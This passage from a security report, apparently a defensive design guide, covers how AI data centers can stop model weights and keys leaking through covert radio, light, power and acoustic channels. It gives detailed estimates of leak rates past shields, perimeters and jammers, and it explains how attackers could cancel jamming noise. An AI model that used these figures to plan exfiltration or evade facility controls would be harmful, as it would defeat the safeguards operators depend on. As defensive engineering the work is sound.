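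The shield will often have to change too. Moving the reference cluster to Vera Rubin racks roughly doubles its power, which requires more filters and coolant. Operators can avoid cutting new holes by building in spare openings and keeping them sealed until needed. NAVFAC's template already includes shielded conduits for future equipment.

A hall shield makes equipment replacement easier than pod shields do, because crews can rearrange the racks and the cables between them without altering the shield. The Corps of Engineers chapter favors one large shield for this reason and because it has fewer openings to maintain. With pod shields, each new generation of racks may need a new entry panel and a new test. If the operator replaces all 64 pods over five years, about 13 a year, testing takes 34 to 171 crew-days annually. With one crew working a single shift, the pods' idle time would reduce the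 cluster's capacity by 0.15% to 0.7%. That is tolerable if the tests are part of the installation schedule, since the racks are off then anyway.

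## Controlled perimeters and separation distances

Distance weakens a signal much as a shield does, but without seals that wear out. If a signal is too weak to use at the nearest place a hostile receiver could be put, the equipment needs no further protection against that receiver. US TEMPEST guidance calls this approach zoning. It depends on a controlled perimeter, the boundary within which the operator can find and remove a hostile receiver.

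### Inspectable space and TEMPEST zones

US documents call the area inside the perimeter "inspectable space." NSTISS's *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995), issued by a government committee on communications security, defines it as the three-dimensional space around sensitive equipment where eavesdropping is impractical or where someone has legal authority to find and remove the eavesdropper. STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST* (2025), a current defense checklist, adds to the second condition that someone must also exercise that authority.

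The U.S. Air Force's *Emission Security Countermeasures Reviews* (2001) explains when eavesdropping is "impractical" by asking readers to imagine being a spymaster, who would hesitate to risk a trained specialist and several receivers near a military base. It even allows exposed ground outside the fence to count as inspectable space. That reasoning is weaker for covert channels, because an attacker can receive the signal through an unattended radio gateway in the neighborhood. A company also has less authority than an air base and cannot search cars on a public road. A private operator's perimeter should therefore normally end at the property line.

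Zoning rates both buildings and equipment. A building with less than 20 m of inspectable space around its equipment is in zone A, one with 20 to 100 m is in zone B, and one with more than 100 m is in zone C. Equipment gets a matching letter according to the distance it needs, with A for up to 1 m, B for up to 20 m and C for up to 100 m. Untested equipment, which would include ordinary accelerator racks, counts as zone C. A 100 m margin around the reference cluster's hall covers 5.6 hectares (14 acres), about 19 times the area of the hall.

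Walls can replace some of that land. The zones are 16 dB apart, and the Air Force manual lists about 20 dB of attenuation for a poured concrete floor, which is enough to move up one zone. But the manual lists 20 dB for 6 inches of reinforced concrete and only 12 dB for an 8-inch wall, so an operator should measure the actual building. NSTISS describes such a survey, which compares readings in four bands between 10 MHz and 1 GHz with a reference taken 20 m away in an open field.

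Zone ratings are only a starting point for defending against covert channels, because the survey stops far below the top frequencies of accelerator links and the equipment ratings cover only unintentional emanations, not signals from malware or planted transmitters.

### How quickly signals weaken

In open space, a radio wave spreads out over a growing sphere. The loss between two simple antennas is

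L = 20 log₁₀(4πd / λ) dB,

where d is the distance and λ is the wavelength. At 800 MHz, λ is 37.5 cm, so the loss is about 30 dB at 1 m and 90 dB at 1 km. Every doubling of distance adds 6 dB and every tenfold increase adds 20 dB. Moving a fence from 100 m to 1 km therefore weakens the signal by about as much as the Air Force's concrete floor. Matching a 100 dB shield would take 100,000 times the distance.

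Close to a compact source, magnetic fields fall much faster, by 18 dB per doubling of distance. COVID-bit's signals lie below 60 kHz, where the near field extends about 800 m. The signal from one of Guri's desktop computers fell from 28 dB above the noise at 1 m to 12 dB at 2 m. If it fell by 18 dB per doubling beyond that, it would be 48 dB below the noise at 20 m. Even a small perimeter is effective against such a signal, provided no wiring carries it farther.

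### A link budget at 1 km

A link budget adds up every gain and loss between sender and receiver. This one makes four assumptions:

- One machine leaks −50 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt), or 10 nanowatts, at 800 MHz. US emission limits for home computers allow roughly this much in a narrow band, and those for commercial equipment about ten times as much.
- The receiver is 1 km away with a clear line of sight.
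- Its antenna adds 20 dB.
- The noise is −171 dBm per hertz, 3 dB above the thermal minimum at room temperature.

The received signal is then

−50 − 90.5 + 20 = −120.5 dBm.

This is 50.5 dB above the noise in one hertz, a ratio of about 112,000. If the sender can spread its signal over as wide a band as it likes, the weak-signal form of the Shannon–Hartley law gives

C ≈ 1.44 × 112,000 ≈ 160,000 b/s.

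At that rate, a terabyte of weights would leak in about 19 months. A 100 dB shield divides the rate by ten billion, to one bit every 17 hours, so a 256-bit key would take six months to leak. To keep the key safe for a year, the operator needs another 3 dB of attenuation, for example by moving the fence out to 1.4 km.

Protecting weights is much easier. At a distance of 1 km, 22 dB of shielding limits one machine's leak to 1 kb/s. If each of the 512 racks leaks −50 dBm in its own slice of the spectrum, the unshielded total is 83 Mb/s, enough to leak the terabyte in 27 hours. Limiting the combined rate to 1 kb/s takes 49 dB of shielding.

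The next table uses the same leak and noise for other receivers. The distances and antenna gains are assumptions.

| Receiver | Distance | Antenna gain | Ceiling without a shield | Time to leak a terabyte, no shield | Time to leak a key, 100 dB shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond a distant fence | 1 km | 20 dB | 160 kb/s | 19 months | 6 months |
| Drone above the roof | 100 m | 6 dB | 640 kb/s | 5 months | 7 weeks |
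| Van on a nearby road | 50 m | 20 dB | 65 Mb/s | 34 hours | 11 hours |
| Phone in the hall, outside a pod's shield | 10 m | 0 dB | 16 Mb/s | 6 days | 2 days |
| Neighboring tenant | 3 m | 0 dB | 180 Mb/s | 12 hours | 4 hours |

Real receivers would do worse than these ceilings. The law assumes ideal coding, while malware can only switch hardware between crude states. Mobile networks also use frequencies around 800 MHz, so outdoor noise is often well above the thermal minimum. Trees and buildings weaken the signal, and ground reflections can make it fall by 12 dB each time the distance doubles at long range. At one bit in 17 hours, the receiver would also have to track the computer's drifting clock for the full duration of each bit.

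But the attacker can also improve the receiver. A 10 m dish would have about 16 dB more gain than the assumed antenna, enough to offset a sixfold increase in distance, so an operator should not assume that the attacker's equipment is poor.

### Perimeters of large AI campuses

Some AI campuses are large enough for a 1 km separation distance, but many are not. Microsoft said in 2025 that its Fairwater site in Wisconsin covers 315 acres (1.3 km²). No point on a site of that area can be more than about 640 m from the boundary, whatever the site's shape. Meta's Hyperion project in Louisiana started with about 2,250 acres (9.1 km²), where the maximum distance is 1.7 km. Only the center of a circular site would reach these limits. Halls spread across the land are closer to the boundary, and the security fence may enclose only part of the site.

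Most published attacks reached only a few meters. In *AIR-FI*, Guri (2020) made computer memory emit signals in the 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi band. Two ordinary workstations sent 100 b/s over about 2 m, and a third machine with overclocked memory reached 8 m. The longest range in the earlier comparison was 132 m, for the video-cable attack with a software-defined radio.

A 640 m perimeter is almost five times that range, but the extra distance weakens the signal by only 14 dB, less than the larger dish would add. The fence is therefore a strong defense against the weak, slow channels but a much less certain one against the best radio channels.

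A short range in an experiment does not establish a safe distance, because a signal can be stronger farther away. COVID-bit reports a signal 4.7 dB above the noise at 2.5 m but 7.1 dB above it at 6 m, though the measurements were made in different places with different antennas. One of the AIR-FI workstations produced a stronger signal at 180 cm than at 90 cm, perhaps because of reflections. A planner should use the highest reading anywhere outside the perimeter rather than an average range.

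### Roads, drones and long conductors

The distance to the nearest public road often matters more than the size of the site. In the link budget, a van parked 50 m from the racks could receive the terabyte in 34 hours. Guards would probably notice a van that stayed that long, but it could receive a key in a moment. NSTISS's *TEMPEST Countermeasures for Facilities* (1993) tells reviewers to examine control over parking and adjacent land. If a road runs close by, the operator can place offices, warehouses or cooling equipment on that side and the accelerators on the other.

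A drone 100 m above the roof also bypasses the perimeter fence, although its short flights limit how much data it can collect. It could record about 145 megabytes in 30 minutes at 640 kb/s, so a terabyte would take nearly 7,000 flights. Landing a small receiver on the roof would be more useful to the attacker because it could stay there for months, so patrols should include roof inspections. Private operators in the US generally have no authority to bring down a drone, so it is hard to count the airspace as inspectable.

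Wires and pipes can carry signals past the fence with much less loss than open air. US guidance calls such unintended paths fortuitous conductors. They include water and gas pipes, air ducts and alarm wiring. For pipes and ducts, NSTISS puts the usual non-conductive section at the edge of the inspectable space, subject to fire and building codes. A campus can keep its coolant loops and ducts entirely inside the fence, leaving only the utility connections to treat.

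Signals on power lines are harder to contain within a perimeter. Under NSTISS's guidance, the 100 kVA exemption from power filters applies only if the site's transformer is inside the inspectable space. A campus can meet that condition, but slow changes in the whole site's load can still be detected outside any practical perimeter.

### Receivers inside the fence

Separation distance stops being a protection once someone carries a receiver inside the perimeter. In the link budget, a phone with no special antenna 10 m from a rack has a ceiling 100 times as high as that of the directional antenna 1 km away. The phone's owner doesn't have to be working for the attacker. AIR-FI assumes that the attacker has infected the Wi-Fi chip of an employee's phone, a laptop or a building sensor, which then sends the data over the internet.

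Contractors bring laptops and test instruments, some of which are sensitive radio receivers. The safest arrangement is for the operator to provide tools that stay on site and never connect to an outside network. Building sensors should use wired connections, and the operator should treat the sensors' data as a possible route for leaking information. NSTISS recommends prohibiting wireless administrative equipment in secure facilities in all cases.

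Government facilities have equally strict rules about the devices people bring in. DISA, the US defense department's information technology agency, bars all personal portable devices from rooms for intelligence material and requires express authorization for government-owned ones. Defense inspectors check that nobody uses unauthorized phones or laptops near classified systems, according to STIG Viewer (2025). These rules are hard to enforce partly because the devices are no longer obvious. The Department of Energy's *Controlled Articles* (2025) lists watches, tennis shoes and cups among the items that now contain Bluetooth, sometimes without their owners' knowledge.

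Staff need somewhere to leave phones and other devices. *UFC 4-010-05* (2023), the US defense department's criteria for designing secure buildings, calls for lockable metal cabinets outside the main entrance, at least 3 m from equipment that handles unencrypted secrets. That distance is too short to prevent covert channels, because a phone left on in a locker can still receive signals, and the AIR-FI covert channel reached 8 m. An AI operator should put the lockers at the outer gate, or at least outside the shielded building.

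The Air Force manual's older spacing rules have the same weakness. They require personal phones to stay 10 m from equipment that handles secrets, and wireless networks 5 m. Phones are exempt if the owner disables incoming calls. A short-term visitor may keep a hand-held radio switched on, because visitors usually move around. These rules make sense against a transmitter that accidentally picks up a secret signal and rebroadcasts it, but a visitor can record a key in only a few seconds beside a rack. A complete ban on personal devices is simpler and safer.

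Escorts can stop a visitor from placing a receiver or lingering beside a rack, but they cannot see whether a watch is recording. A good layout reduces the number of escorts a site needs. *UFC 4-010-05* places the most sensitive area at the center of a large building, on an upper floor or in the basement, with less sensitive controlled areas around it and utility rooms outside. With this layout, technicians who service pumps and switchgear have no reason to enter the accelerator hall.

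The labor is manageable at this scale. At 30 seconds per screening, the 500 daily passages assumed for the hall's doors require about four guard-hours a day. Finding a deliberately hidden device is a separate problem that requires searches and radio monitoring.

### Red/black separation

Secrets can also leak from one wire to another. Red/black separation keeps equipment and cables that carry unencrypted secrets (red) away from those that carry only encrypted or harmless data (black). Otherwise, a telephone or alarm cable could pick up a red signal and carry it outside.

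For untested equipment, NSTISS recommends 1 m between a red processor and any black wire that leaves the inspectable space or connects to a radio transmitter. In buildings with less than 100 m of inspectable space, it also recommends 3 m between red processors and transmitters. The current checklist calls for only 30 cm for black wires that leave the space directly, but it is written for tactical military sites, and specialists can require more. According to STIG Viewer, red and black cables need 5 cm between them, or 15 cm if they run in parallel for more than 30 m, unless metal conduit separates them.

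These gaps are easy to provide along cable trays but not inside an accelerator rack. The rack is only 0.6 m wide, so a copper management cable cannot stay 1 m from every accelerator. Optical fiber solves most of this problem, because NSTISS allows red and black fibers to share a tray if they are in separate cables without metal parts. An operator can therefore use fiber for every data connection that leaves a rack.

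The separation distances limit only accidental coupling, so they are a useful wiring standard but do not replace filters on copper lines that have to leave the perimeter.

### Purpose-built campuses and shared buildings

On a purpose-built campus, one operator can control the fence, internal roads, visitors and utility routes. In a colocation building, where several customers rent space from a landlord, each customer may control only the space inside a wire cage. Another customer can install a receiver a few meters away, with its own power and internet connection, and keep it there for years. Under the link budget, that receiver could collect the terabyte in 12 hours, and the victim would have no right to inspect it.

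NSTISS warns that extra precautions may be necessary when inspectable space is less than 8 m or when a facility shares a wall, floor or ceiling with an uninspectable area. A colocation customer often faces both problems. The landlord's staff also carry phones and maintain pipes, ducts and power lines that pass through several customers' areas.

The reference cluster draws up to 85 MW and would probably fill a building by itself, so neighbors are mainly a problem for smaller clusters. Renting the surrounding rooms and leaving them empty helps only a little, because moving the nearest neighbor from 3 m to 30 m adds 20 dB of attenuation, far less than is needed to protect a key. A customer who must stay in a shared building should rely on a shielded enclosure and treat everything outside it as hostile.

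## Servers without radios, speakers, microphones and indicator lights

Shielding and distance do little against a transmitter or receiver that the operator has installed inside the hall. Data halls may contain wireless sensors, cameras and microphones, and the servers in a large cluster have hundreds of thousands of small lights. Most of these parts are convenient but not essential, so an operator can do without them, but the servers still need memory, power supplies, fans and cables.

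### What the rack and the hall contain

A GB300 rack contains few optional transmitters apart from its lights. Lenovo's *Technical specifications* lists no radio, speaker or microphone in the compute tray, the management switch or the power shelf. The tray has a USB port and a Mini DisplayPort connector for a monitor. A video cable left in the connector could serve as an antenna, as in the LoRa attack, so staff should block both ports and lock the cables away.

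A part's absence from a manual is only weak evidence that the board doesn't have it. Supermicro's *X14DBG-GD User's Manual* (2026) covers a current board for GPU servers. Its parts table lists no buzzer, but the manual has an appendix on beep codes and says undocumented components are for internal testing. *X14DBG-SP*, the manual for a similar board, warns that the installed components may differ from the pictures. The *Super X13DEG-OAD User's Manual* has much the same caveats for the previous generation. The buyer therefore needs to see the complete parts list or inspect the board.

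Some other servers, which might be in the support racks, can have a radio. *Understanding Quick Sync 2 for Dell EMC PowerEdge 14th Gen Servers and MX7000 Chassis* (Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes a Bluetooth and Wi-Fi module that lets staff manage a server from a phone, typically from up to 10 m away. The module is optional, according to Dell's *Help Me Choose*. At an assumed 20 Mb/s, a Wi-Fi link could leak a terabyte of weights in less than five days.

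Building equipment is more useful to an attacker as a receiver than as a transmitter. A smart power strip measures the current at each outlet, so it can record a signal that malware sends by varying a server's load. A security camera can record blinking lights. Some operators use microphones to detect worn bearings in pumps and fans, and those microphones could pick up a signal sent as sound. All of these devices may pass their data to a building network that the attacker has already entered.

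| Part | Leave out when ordering | Remove or disconnect | Disable in firmware | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motherboard buzzer | Best choice | Unsolder or unplug it | Turn off beeps | Only muffles it |
| Wireless management module | Best choice | Shut down the server and take it out | Turn off access | Foil is unreliable |
| Status lights | Needs a custom build | May damage the board | Turn off, if the vendor allows it | Usually the best choice |
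| Wireless environmental sensors | Buy wired ones | Take them down | Turn off the radio | Spoils the readings |
| Smart power strips | Buy strips without meters | Unplug the network cable | Turn off metering | No effect on metering |
| Cameras | Only where guards can do without them | Keep them off outside networks | Mask the racks in the picture | Block the view of the racks |
| Maintenance microphones | Best choice | Unplug them | Mute them | Only muffles them |

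GB300 racks have power shelves instead of power strips, so the strips are mainly in the support racks. But each shelf has its own management port, and its power readings need the same protection.

An operator who wants to keep a maintenance sensor can limit how much data it passes on. An ordinary microphone recording carries about 700 kb/s. If a small circuit beside the sensor reduces its measurements to one 16-bit number a minute, no signal can get through faster than 0.27 b/s. A 256-bit key would still leak in 16 minutes, so a room with servers that store keys should have no such sensor.

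### Why a missing part is safer than a disabled one

Software can usually undo a firmware setting. Malhotra and colleagues say that Dell's wireless module, for example, will not activate when its access setting is "disabled", but the default is full access, and administrators can change the setting remotely. An attacker who controls the server's management controller, a small separate computer for remote administration, could also change it. Normally somebody must also press a button on the server to activate the module, but modified firmware might be able to bypass this step.

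Disabling a radio in firmware is also harder to verify than removing it. Staff have to rely on the firmware's report that the radio is off, and compromised firmware can report a false status, whereas anyone can see an empty slot. Updates and replacement boards may restore the default setting. Unplugging a part stops malware from using it, but an insider can plug it back in.

It is best to leave a part out before delivery. Dell's module can be removed only when the server is off, so doing so later means downtime for every server that has one.

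### Covering, slowing or disabling the lights

Lenovo's *Compute tray LEDs* describes seven kinds of light on the front of a GB300 tray. If each of the four main network ports has one light and each of the eight drives has two, a tray has 24 lights, a rack has 432 and the reference cluster has about 221,000. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* lists 48 power supplies for the earlier GB200 rack. If a GB300 rack has the same number, with two lights each, the total would be about 270,000, not counting network switches.

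Software can control some lights. According to NVIDIA's *QM97XX 1U NDR 400Gbps InfiniBand Switch Systems User Manual*, an administrator can turn a switch's blue locator light on or off with a single command. The fastest blinking that Lenovo lists for the tray is four flashes a second, or eight changes between on and off. At one bit per change, a single light would leak a 256-bit key in 32 seconds. A camera that could see all 432 tray lights on a rack would collect about 3.5 kb/s, and would need 73 years to collect a terabyte.

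The lights would also threaten weights if they could flicker much faster. If every tray light on a rack could reach the 4 kb/s reported for a disk's indicator light, the total would be 1.7 Mb/s, enough to leak the terabyte in under two months. A dedicated light sensor could read such signals, though an ordinary camera is too slow. Buyers should ask whether a circuit or firmware limits the blinking speed, because malware could remove a firmware limit.

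Leaving out windows is the easiest defense against cameras outside the hall, and it doesn't make technicians' work harder. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protection against the most capable states, prohibits windows unless safety codes require them. But this doesn't protect against an employee's phone or a hacked security camera inside the hall.

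Opaque covers block light at any blinking speed. At ten seconds per sticker, covering all the tray lights would take about 600 hours, and some stickers would eventually fall off. A solid door on each rack would be simpler, but the fans in GB300 trays need to draw air from the front. Vera Rubin compute trays have no fans, which makes a solid door much more practical. The metal wall of a pod enclosure also blocks light, although honeycomb vents let some through unless the duct behind them bends.

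Filtering lets technicians see the lights but slows down their changes. A circuit with a time constant of one second limits the bandwidth to about 0.16 Hz. If the light reaches the attacker's sensor 40 dB above the noise, the limit is

C = 0.16 × log₂(1 + 10,000) ≈ 2.1 b/s.

One light would then take two minutes to leak a key and about 120,000 years to leak a terabyte. Technicians could still read steady colors, but blinking patterns would blur. On Lenovo's trays, for example, a blinking amber fault light means a critical event and a steady one means a non-recoverable event, and the filter would make the two harder to tell apart.

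Disabling the indicator lights hinders technicians more than removing the radios, speakers or microphones. The lights help them find a failed tray among thousands and see whether a network link is up. The activity light on a GB300 drive is green when a technician may remove the drive and white when they may not. In a manual for one of its switches, NVIDIA calls the lights "an important tool for hardware event notification and troubleshooting". A wired terminal in the hall could show most of the same information, but a tray that has failed completely may not send it any data.

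Sixteen of the 24 tray lights belong to the drives, so a buyer who orders trays without front drives eliminates two-thirds of them. Lenovo says both of a drive's lights stay off when no drive is present. The buyer gives up the drives' local storage, which NVIDIA describes as a data cache in the GB200 tray.

A windowless hall, slow indicator lights and a ban on personal cameras are probably enough to protect model weights. Servers that hold keys need opaque covers over their lights, which a technician can lift during a repair.

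### Parts that have to stay

Even a server with no lights or radios can transmit through parts it needs to run. BitJabber generated a radio signal with memory, and COVID-bit did so with power supplies. Cables to disks and monitors have served as antennas. Fans can signal through noise or, as in AiR-ViBeR, through vibration. Operators cannot choose a different type of memory for a GB300 tray, because the processors' memory is built into the board.

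MIRI expects radio emissions from standard server components and signals on power lines to be the most critical channels for an attacker without hidden hardware. Removing optional parts such as speakers and indicator lights stops neither, though firmware limits on fans, clocks and power draw can slow some of these signals.

Removing optional parts also makes hidden ones easier to recognize. MIRI points out that ultrasonic transducers have no legitimate use in AI servers and must be exposed to the air to transmit. An inspector who finds one doesn't need to work out whether it belongs to the normal design. The same would apply to any radio or microphone in a hall that is supposed to have none.

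### Checking what the supplier delivered

An order for stripped hardware is no protection against a supplier who adds a transmitter. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by a policy institute that drew on 21 experts, warns that attackers may tamper with servers, cables, cooling or power systems before installation. The buyer can check deliveries in increasing depth:

1. **Parts list.** The buyer obtains a bill of materials, which names every component and its manufacturer, along with drawings of the circuit boards. Inspectors open a server and compare it with these documents. This can reveal an extra drive or radio module, but not a transmitter hidden inside a legitimate part.
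2. **X-ray comparison.** Inspectors compare X-ray images of the delivered part with those of a known-good one. MIRI notes that this is established practice for finding counterfeit electronics. It fails if the reference part has the same alteration, and thick copper cooling plates can hide what lies beneath them.
3. **Electrical tests.** Inspectors run the server in a shielded room and compare its emissions and power draw with those of a reference unit. A transmitter that stays off during the test can escape notice.
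4. **Teardown.** Specialists take the unit apart, open its chips and examine them under a microscope. This is the most thorough check, but it destroys the unit.

Thiergart and colleagues call for X-ray examination, material analysis and electrical testing of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterward. They also want buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, but these tests check security features, such as whether the chip rejects unsigned firmware, and would not reveal a hidden transmitter.

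MIRI is unsure whether even teardowns favor the defender, but it thinks they would deter many attackers. Checks at delivery have one clear advantage over later searches of the building, which is that they happen before the servers hold any secrets.

### How many units to inspect

Nobody can tear down every server, so inspectors have to choose a random sample. If a fraction p of the units is altered and inspectors check n of them, the probability of finding at least one altered unit is

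P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose 1% are altered and the buyer wants a 95% chance of finding one. Then 0.99ⁿ must be at most 0.05, so

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

which means 299 inspections. The formula assumes that an inspection always recognizes an alteration. If inspectors recognize only a fraction q of the altered units they check, p × q replaces p:

| Units altered | Every alteration recognized | Half recognized | One in ten recognized |
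|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

The last figure is more than three times the reference cluster's 9,216 compute trays. Even these numbers hold only if each inspection has an independent chance of success. If the attacker has designed an implant that the method cannot detect, q is zero and no sample is large enough.

The sample size barely depends on the size of the order, so large buyers can inspect a smaller share of their trays. The 299 inspections cover 3.2% of the cluster's trays but would cover most of a 400-tray order. Opening 299 trays and checking them against the parts list takes about 600 hours, at two hours each. Tearing them all down would destroy more than 16 racks' worth of trays, so a buyer would probably X-ray most of the sample and tear down only a few. Each type of part also needs its own sample, because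 checking trays provides no information about power supplies or cables.

Sampling works best against an attacker who needs many altered machines. If only one of the 9,216 trays is altered, 299 inspections have a 3.2% chance of finding it. The operator can reduce the remaining risk by drawing trays at random for its most sensitive work. If it draws ten from the delivery, the chance of including the altered one is about 0.1%. The supplier must not know in advance which units the buyer will inspect or where each one will go, and the same applies to spare parts that arrive later.

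### What a large buyer can demand

A customer ordering thousands of trays can ask for a version without buzzers, radios or unnecessary lights, while a small buyer generally has to choose from a catalog. The large customer can also make the full bill of materials a condition of the contract, require notice before the manufacturer substitutes a part, obtain reference units for X-ray comparison and station its own inspectors at the factory. Thiergart and colleagues want security requirements to extend to subcontractors, with checks on fourth- and fifth-tier suppliers.

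Buyers have much less influence over chips than over server boards. Thiergart and colleagues say buyers must engage accelerator makers before tapeout, when the design goes to the factory, because security features take years to develop. Even an order of 36,864 accelerators may be too small to persuade a maker to change its chip, though a server maker could easily leave out a buzzer.

A custom order can also help an attacker, because it shows the supplier which machines are going to a sensitive site. A buyer with enough influence should persuade the manufacturer to sell the stripped server as a standard product, so that the buyer's units look the same as other customers'.

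## Radio jamming and acoustic masking

Malware can transmit data using a server's memory, power supplies and cables, even if the server has no lights, radios or speakers. An operator can obscure these signals by adding radio noise (jamming) or sound (acoustic masking). Noise never blocks a channel completely, but it can make the channel too slow to carry large amounts of secret data.

### How added noise lowers capacity

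Take a weak channel 1 MHz wide, with a signal 20 dB below the noise. By the Shannon–Hartley law, its capacity is

C = 1,000,000 × log₂(1 + 0.01) ≈ 14,400 b/s.

With 20 dB more noise, it is

C = 1,000,000 × log₂(1 + 0.0001) ≈ 144 b/s.

Raising the noise a hundredfold cuts a weak channel's capacity by the same factor, so leaking a terabyte of weights takes about 1,800 years instead of 18. A strong channel would lose a much smaller share of its capacity.

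A sender can still get data through by repeating each bit. The copies of the signal add up while the random noise partly cancels, so 100 repetitions recover the lost 20 dB at a hundredth of the speed. At 144 b/s, a 256-bit key leaks in less than two seconds. Preventing the key from leaking for a year would take about 92 dB of added noise.

### Noise that an attacker cannot avoid or remove

The jamming noise has to cover every frequency the sender can use. If it misses 1% of the channel in the example, it leaves a gap 10 kHz wide. A sender that puts all its power into the gap can match the background noise there and reach 10 kb/s, about 70% of the rate without jamming. *First results from three years of GNSS Interference Monitoring* (2020), a study of interference with satellite navigation, describes jamming power outside the target receiver's band as wasted. A defender who doesn't know which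 frequencies malware will use has to waste some power this way.

The noise also has to be unpredictable. According to the satellite study, a receiver that knows the jamming waveform can remove it by generating a copy, matching the copy's timing, phase and strength to the incoming noise, and subtracting it. The defender therefore needs either a physical noise source or a cryptographic generator with a secret seed (the number that determines its output). A physical source is safer, because an attacker who recorded a signal jammed with a generator could subtract the noise years later if the seed leaked.

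An attacker with several antennas can suppress noise without knowing its waveform, because the signal and the noise arrive from different directions. *Towards an AI-Driven Universal Anti-Jamming Solution with Convolutional Interference Cancellation Network* (2022) reports a receiver that got one bit in a million wrong when the jammer was 63 times (18 dB) as strong as the signal. The test ran over cables, and the method fails if the sender and the jammer are in line with the receiver. A shield with a single small leak therefore favors the defender, since the signal and the noise then come from the same point. Several leaks would give the attacker different mixtures of signal and noise to compare.

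### A jammer inside the enclosure

MIRI proposes directional jammers inside each pod's metal enclosure, aimed at individual racks. They need little power. In the earlier link budget, one machine leaks 10 nanowatts. Limiting that leak to 1 kb/s in a 1 GHz band takes noise 62 dB stronger than the signal, about 14 milliwatts, if both weaken equally on the way out. Masking 512 such leaks takes 7 W in total, or about 0.1 W per pod. If the attacker's antenna can pick out one pod at a time, each pod needs the full 7 W. Extending the same noise up to 50 GHz would take about 370 W per pod and several sets of amplifiers and antennas.

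However, a jammer inside a shield does not add its decibels to the shield's, because the shield weakens the noise along with the signal. Let S and J be the signal and jamming power that would reach the attacker's receiver without a shield, a the fraction that the shield lets through, and N₀ the receiver's own noise. Then

S/N = aS / (aJ + N₀).

The jammer adds almost no protection when the shield is good enough to keep aJ far below N₀, and the shield adds almost none when it is so poor that aJ dominates the noise, because a then cancels out of the signal-to-noise ratio. MIRI's formula divides the weakened signal by the full jamming power. That is correct only if the noise reaches the receiver without crossing the shield, as it would if the receiver were hidden in a neighboring pod with its own jammer. The earlier split of an 82 dB task into 50 dB of shielding and 32 dB of noise also assumes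 this.

An internal jammer is still a useful backup. If a seal fails and the jammer's noise dominates, a larger dish does not help the attacker, because it strengthens the signal and the noise equally. To counter an insider's phone, the operator could put the jammer in the aisles, outside the pod shields but inside a hall shield. The phone would then receive the noise at full strength but a signal weakened by the pod shields.

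MIRI expects jamming to be harmless to the electronics but cites no test. At 1 m in open space, a 0.1 W transmitter produces a field of a little under 2 volts per meter, and a 7 W transmitter about 15. Echoes in a metal box would raise these figures. Civilian immunity tests for computers typically use 3 volts per meter, so the lower power is probably safe, but the higher one needs to be tested on running racks.

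A 60 dB shield reduces 7 W of noise to 7 microwatts outside the pod. About 1 nanowatt of that falls within a 120 kHz band, a tenth of what US limits allow for a home computer. All 64 pods together would exceed the home limit but not the commercial one. An open door lets out far more noise. Switching the jammer off when the door opens would protect outside radio users but leave the malware's signal unmasked, so operators should shut down the racks first or use a vestibule with one door always closed.

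In *RAMBO*, Guri lists interference, high cost and power consumption as drawbacks of external jamming, though the power hardly matters next to a pod's 1.25 MW. He also warns that the jamming equipment can become a security threat. The jammer is the strongest transmitter in the room, and an attacker who controlled it could hide data in the noise. It should therefore have no network connection and take no data from the machines around it.

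### Look-through

A jammer also blinds the defender's own sensors. In electronic warfare, "look-through" means listening for hostile signals while jamming. MIRI distinguishes between interrupted and continuous look-through.

In interrupted look-through, the jammer stops for brief, unpredictable moments while a sensor listens. Each pause has to end before a planted transmitter can detect it and stop sending, which is difficult because radio crosses a 6 m pod in 20 nanoseconds. Malware on stock hardware usually cannot detect the pauses, but its receiver outside can, and can discard whatever it records while the jammer is on. In the 1 MHz example, pausing the jammer 1% of the time doubles the leak to almost 290 b/s. Short pauses also make weak signals hard to find. A 10-microsecond recording cannot separate frequencies less than about 100 kHz apart, so the sensor has to combine recordings from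 many pauses.

In continuous look-through, the jammer never stops, and the sensor uses a copy of the noise waveform to subtract the noise. MIRI cites *Known-Interference Cancellation in Cooperative Jamming* (Pärlin, Riihonen and colleagues, 2023), which reports removing 39 dB with ordinary radios. Three radios were placed about half a meter apart in a chamber that absorbs echoes. One sent data, one sent noise 4 MHz wide, and the third received both. The receiver had the original noise waveform but had to estimate how the path and the mismatch between the radios' clocks had changed it. Distortion and rapid clock variations in the received noise prevented further cancellation.

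Other experiments have canceled more of the interference. Pärlin, Turunen and colleagues (2024), in *High-Power Cooperative Jamming with Nonlinear Known-Interference Cancellation*, also modeled the distortion in the jammer's amplifier. Over cables, they removed 56 to 65 dB of the jamming, compared with 33 to 51 dB without that step. Outdoors, the results were about 3 dB worse. Their jamming noise was only 200 kHz wide. Doty, Jackson and Goeckel, in *Analog Cancellation of a Known Remote Interference*, removed more than 40 dB, and at times more than 50 dB, before the receiver digitized the signal.

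None of these experiments resembles a pod full of accelerators, and MIRI's design has no prototype. Three differences could matter:

- **Bandwidth.** A 1 GHz band is 250 times as wide as the noise in the 39 dB experiment. A sensor could work through the band in slices, but it would miss short transmissions elsewhere.
- **Echoes.** The outdoor receiver needed 41 coefficients to model the signal path, while the cabled one needed 5. If echoes in a metal enclosure last a microsecond, a receiver taking a billion samples a second needs about 1,000, and they change whenever someone moves inside.
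- **Other signals.** Pärlin, Byman and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Feedback-Aided Known-Interference Cancellation*, found that a data signal 50 dB above the receiver's noise left at least 20 dB of uncancelled jamming. Reconstructing and subtracting the data signal as well reduced this to at most 8 dB. That method requires a signal with a known structure, which the normal emissions of eight racks don't have.

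The defender has one advantage over these experiments in that it owns both the jammer and the sensor. It can run them from the same clock and send the sensor a copy of the noise by cable.

### The law on jamming

A private company in the United States cannot legally operate a radio jammer, even on its own property. *Cell Jammers, GPS Jammers, and Other Jamming Devices* (2012), an advisory from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US radio regulator, says that only authorized federal users may do so. It is also illegal to import, advertise, sell or ship jammers, though the FCC (2014) notes a narrow exception for marketing them to the federal government.

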